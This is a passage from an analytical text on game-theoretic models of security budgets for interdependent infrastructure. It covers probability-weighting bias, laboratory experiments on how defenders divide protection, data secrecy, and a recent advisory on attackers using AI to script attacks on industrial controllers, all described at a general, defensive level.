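Mistakes in quantal response are random, but people also misjudge probabilities in a consistent direction. Psychologists and economists have found that people tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. A common formula for this, from Drazen Prelec, turns a true probability *p* into a perceived one:

perceived probability = e^(−(−ln p)^α)

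If α is 1, the person perceives probabilities correctly. If α is 0.6, a 1% chance feels like 8% and a 99% chance feels like 94%. Adding just enough protection to an unprotected link to lower an intruder's chance of getting through from 100% to 99% then feels like a drop of six percentage points.

Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs*, worked out how this affects a security budget. In their example, an intruder must cross a first link, then one of two routes with two links each, then a last link to reach the target. Each unit of money spent on a link divides the chance of crossing it by *e*, or about 2.7. The best plan is to spend everything on the first link, the last link or both, because the intruder must cross them whichever route it takes. Money spent on one of the two routes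 does nothing against an intruder who takes the other.

A defender with α = 0.6 puts about 37% of the budget on the first link, 37% on the last and 6.5% on each of the four links in between. With a budget of 5, this biased plan raises the intruder's true chance of success from 0.7% under the best plan to 1.3%. With a budget of 10, the biased plan is 3.7 times as risky as the best one, but both risks are below 0.02%. The study's case of an attack on a solar generator and a vehicle charging station shows the same pattern, with the ratio rising as the budget grows. An operator should therefore look at the absolute risk as well as the ratio.

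The study also defines a "price of behavioral anarchy", the total cost at the worst equilibrium of biased owners divided by the lowest cost a single unbiased planner could achieve. This ratio can be as high as e^B, where *B* is the owners' total budget, so a budget of 5 allows a ratio of about 148. In the example that approaches this limit, a long chain of owners each protect only their own link, and unbiased owners could make the same choices. Much of the worst-case ratio therefore comes from separate ownership rather than bias.

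An owner's bias can even help neighbouring owners. In one example, an intruder has to pass through the first owner's asset to reach the second's. An unbiased second owner spends everything on the last link, which does not protect the first owner. A biased second owner (α = 0.6) spreads some money to earlier links, and the owners' total expected cost falls from 16.42 to 1.13.

### What people did in the laboratory

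*MORSHED* (Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues, 2020) tested these predictions on 145 students. Each student played ten rounds on each of two small networks. In each round, they divided 24 units of defence among the network's links, then learned whether the attack had succeeded. They received $5 for taking part, plus $7.50 for each network if their defence held in a randomly chosen round.

In the first network, every route to the target crossed one critical link, and the best plan was to put all 24 units there. Only 27% of the students did, though the students as a whole put slightly more on that link in later rounds. In the second network, the best plan put nothing on the link between the two routes, even for someone who misjudged probabilities. Only 29% of the students left that link empty, so probability weighting can't be the whole explanation.

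Woods and colleagues, whose team had several of the same members, found similar signs in their experiment. Students who misjudged probabilities more also divided their defences differently, but this held even in networks where probability weighting should have made no difference. The team also found that some people habitually spread money evenly over whatever options they see, and some prefer to stop an attacker early or late on the route, although neither position is safer.

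Some of these habits do much more harm than others. The table uses the formula and budget from their design, in which two routes of three links share one link.

| How the defender divides 24 units | On the shared link | On each of the other four links | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 24 | 0 | 27% |
| Misjudges probabilities (α = 0.6) | 19 | 1.3 | 31% |
| Spreads evenly | 4.8 | 4.8 | 45% |

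Spreading defenses evenly adds more than four times as much risk as misjudging the probabilities. A manager who wants to correct only one of these habits should choose the first, and start by asking staff which links every route must cross.

The students had a complete and accurate map of the network, which a utility seldom has. If an intruder might find an unmapped route around the shared link, it is reasonable to spend some of the budget elsewhere. Letchford and Vorobeychik's adjustment for missing links is based on the same reasoning. The experiments therefore show that spreading the budget was a mistake in the laboratory network, but an auditor can't conclude that a real utility is making the same mistake just because it spreads its budget.

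Professionals may not do better than students. The *MORSHED* paper cites a review of 13 studies that compared the two groups. Nine found no difference in behaviour, and only one found that professionals followed the theory more closely. Other research it cites found cybersecurity professionals' perceptions of probability as biased as the general public's.

Practice might reduce defenders' bias if the feedback is good enough. In the *MORSHED* simulations, a biased defender was more than 90% likely to behave without bias after 100 rounds. But this defender learned the true expected loss from its plan after each round. A utility usually finds out only whether something went wrong, and it may wait years between serious attacks.

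Software that calculates the plan would avoid the bias if staff follow the plan. Woods and colleagues cite evidence that security experts tend to ignore algorithmic advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement. The airport program's warning about overrides is a practical compromise, since staff keep control but can see when their changes make the schedule worse. Some modellers instead include human attitudes to risk in the game, as Wu and colleagues did for both players in their Stackelberg model of a power grid with cascading failures.

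### What operators won't publish

Woods and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment partly because firms keep their security spending confidential and may not reveal what went wrong in a breach until months or years later. Data on how networks depend on one another are at least as sensitive, since an attacker could choose targets from a list of the pumps that a substation can't operate without.

Researchers have mostly made do with small or invented systems, like the one in the gas-power-water game. Even the model of the Polish grid has an invented communications layer.

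Results from one network may not carry over to another. *MORSHED* used the same method to compare biased and unbiased defenders on several artificial attack graphs, assuming that half of all defenders were unbiased. The average loss ranged from 1.3 times the lowest possible loss in the solar and charging example to 5.9 times in a standard 300-node power grid.

An operator can use a model without publishing its data, because its own engineers can run the calculation. Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the result and operators from including their neighbours' equipment, but the neighbours may not need to reveal much. In the earlier game with the cooling water, the substation loses half its load without the pumps, which makes the pumps worth 9. If the guard estimates their worth at anything from 7.3 to 10.9, the expected loss stays within 10% of the best possible. Leaving the dependence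 out raised the loss by 36%. The power company would only have to say that the substation would lose between a third and two-thirds of its load without the pumps, which is much less sensitive than its engineering drawings.

Rough figures are less helpful for deciding whether to buy protection at all. For that, an operator needs to know the losses in money and the chance of an attack, and no neighbour can supply an estimate of that chance.

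### Cheaper attacks

The effort an attack takes is also changing while researchers try to measure it. NSA's August 2026 advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, describes attackers who find exposed controllers through internet scanning services and use AI to write scripts that can read and change the controllers' memory. The scripts use a publicly available programming library and imitate legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies consider the activity mainly reconnaissance and testing, probably in preparation for disruption. They write that AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to develop working attack tools, but give no figure.

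Experts who spoke to Sabin agreed that AI saves attackers time and effort but doesn't fundamentally change how they break in. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks said attackers might once have needed to get a controller or study its technical manuals before they could attack it successfully.

This affects several inputs to the models, most obviously the attacker's cost per strike. When that cost falls, advice about deterrence can quickly go out of date, as the build-attack-repair example showed.

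Advice about dividing a budget may stay valid longer than a forecast of losses. In the sensor game, if AI lets the same attackers do twice as much, a defender who is still the stronger side should expect to lose twice as much. But it should still draw its protection levels at random from the same ranges, because these don't depend on the attacker's budget.

Detection may also get harder, because the scripts look like monitoring software. The expected loss in the control-server example was very sensitive to the chance of finding the intruder, so an operator using old detection records should also calculate the loss with a lower chance.

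Games that charge the attacker separately for each strike also leave out the cost of learning to attack a type of equipment, which an attacker can spread over many victims. Suppose learning to break into one make of controller costs 100, and each break-in then costs 1 and earns 5. The attacker needs 25 victims to break even. If AI lowers the cost of learning to 10, three are enough. A rare controller that wasn't worth studying before may then become a target, so an operator can no longer count on unusual equipment to deter attackers.

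The advisory's main recommendations hold up whatever an attack costs. They include taking controllers off the internet, setting passwords, installing security updates and watching for unusual commands. An operator doesn't need a game-theory model to decide to disconnect a controller that nobody has to reach from outside. The choices are harder for equipment that must stay connected or can't stop for an update. Margaret Cunningham of the security firm Darktrace told Sabin that AI doesn't remove this problem. An operator with 50 such controllers and one maintenance crew has to decide which to update first, and a model of how failures spread can help with that decision even if its estimate of the attacker's costs is poor.
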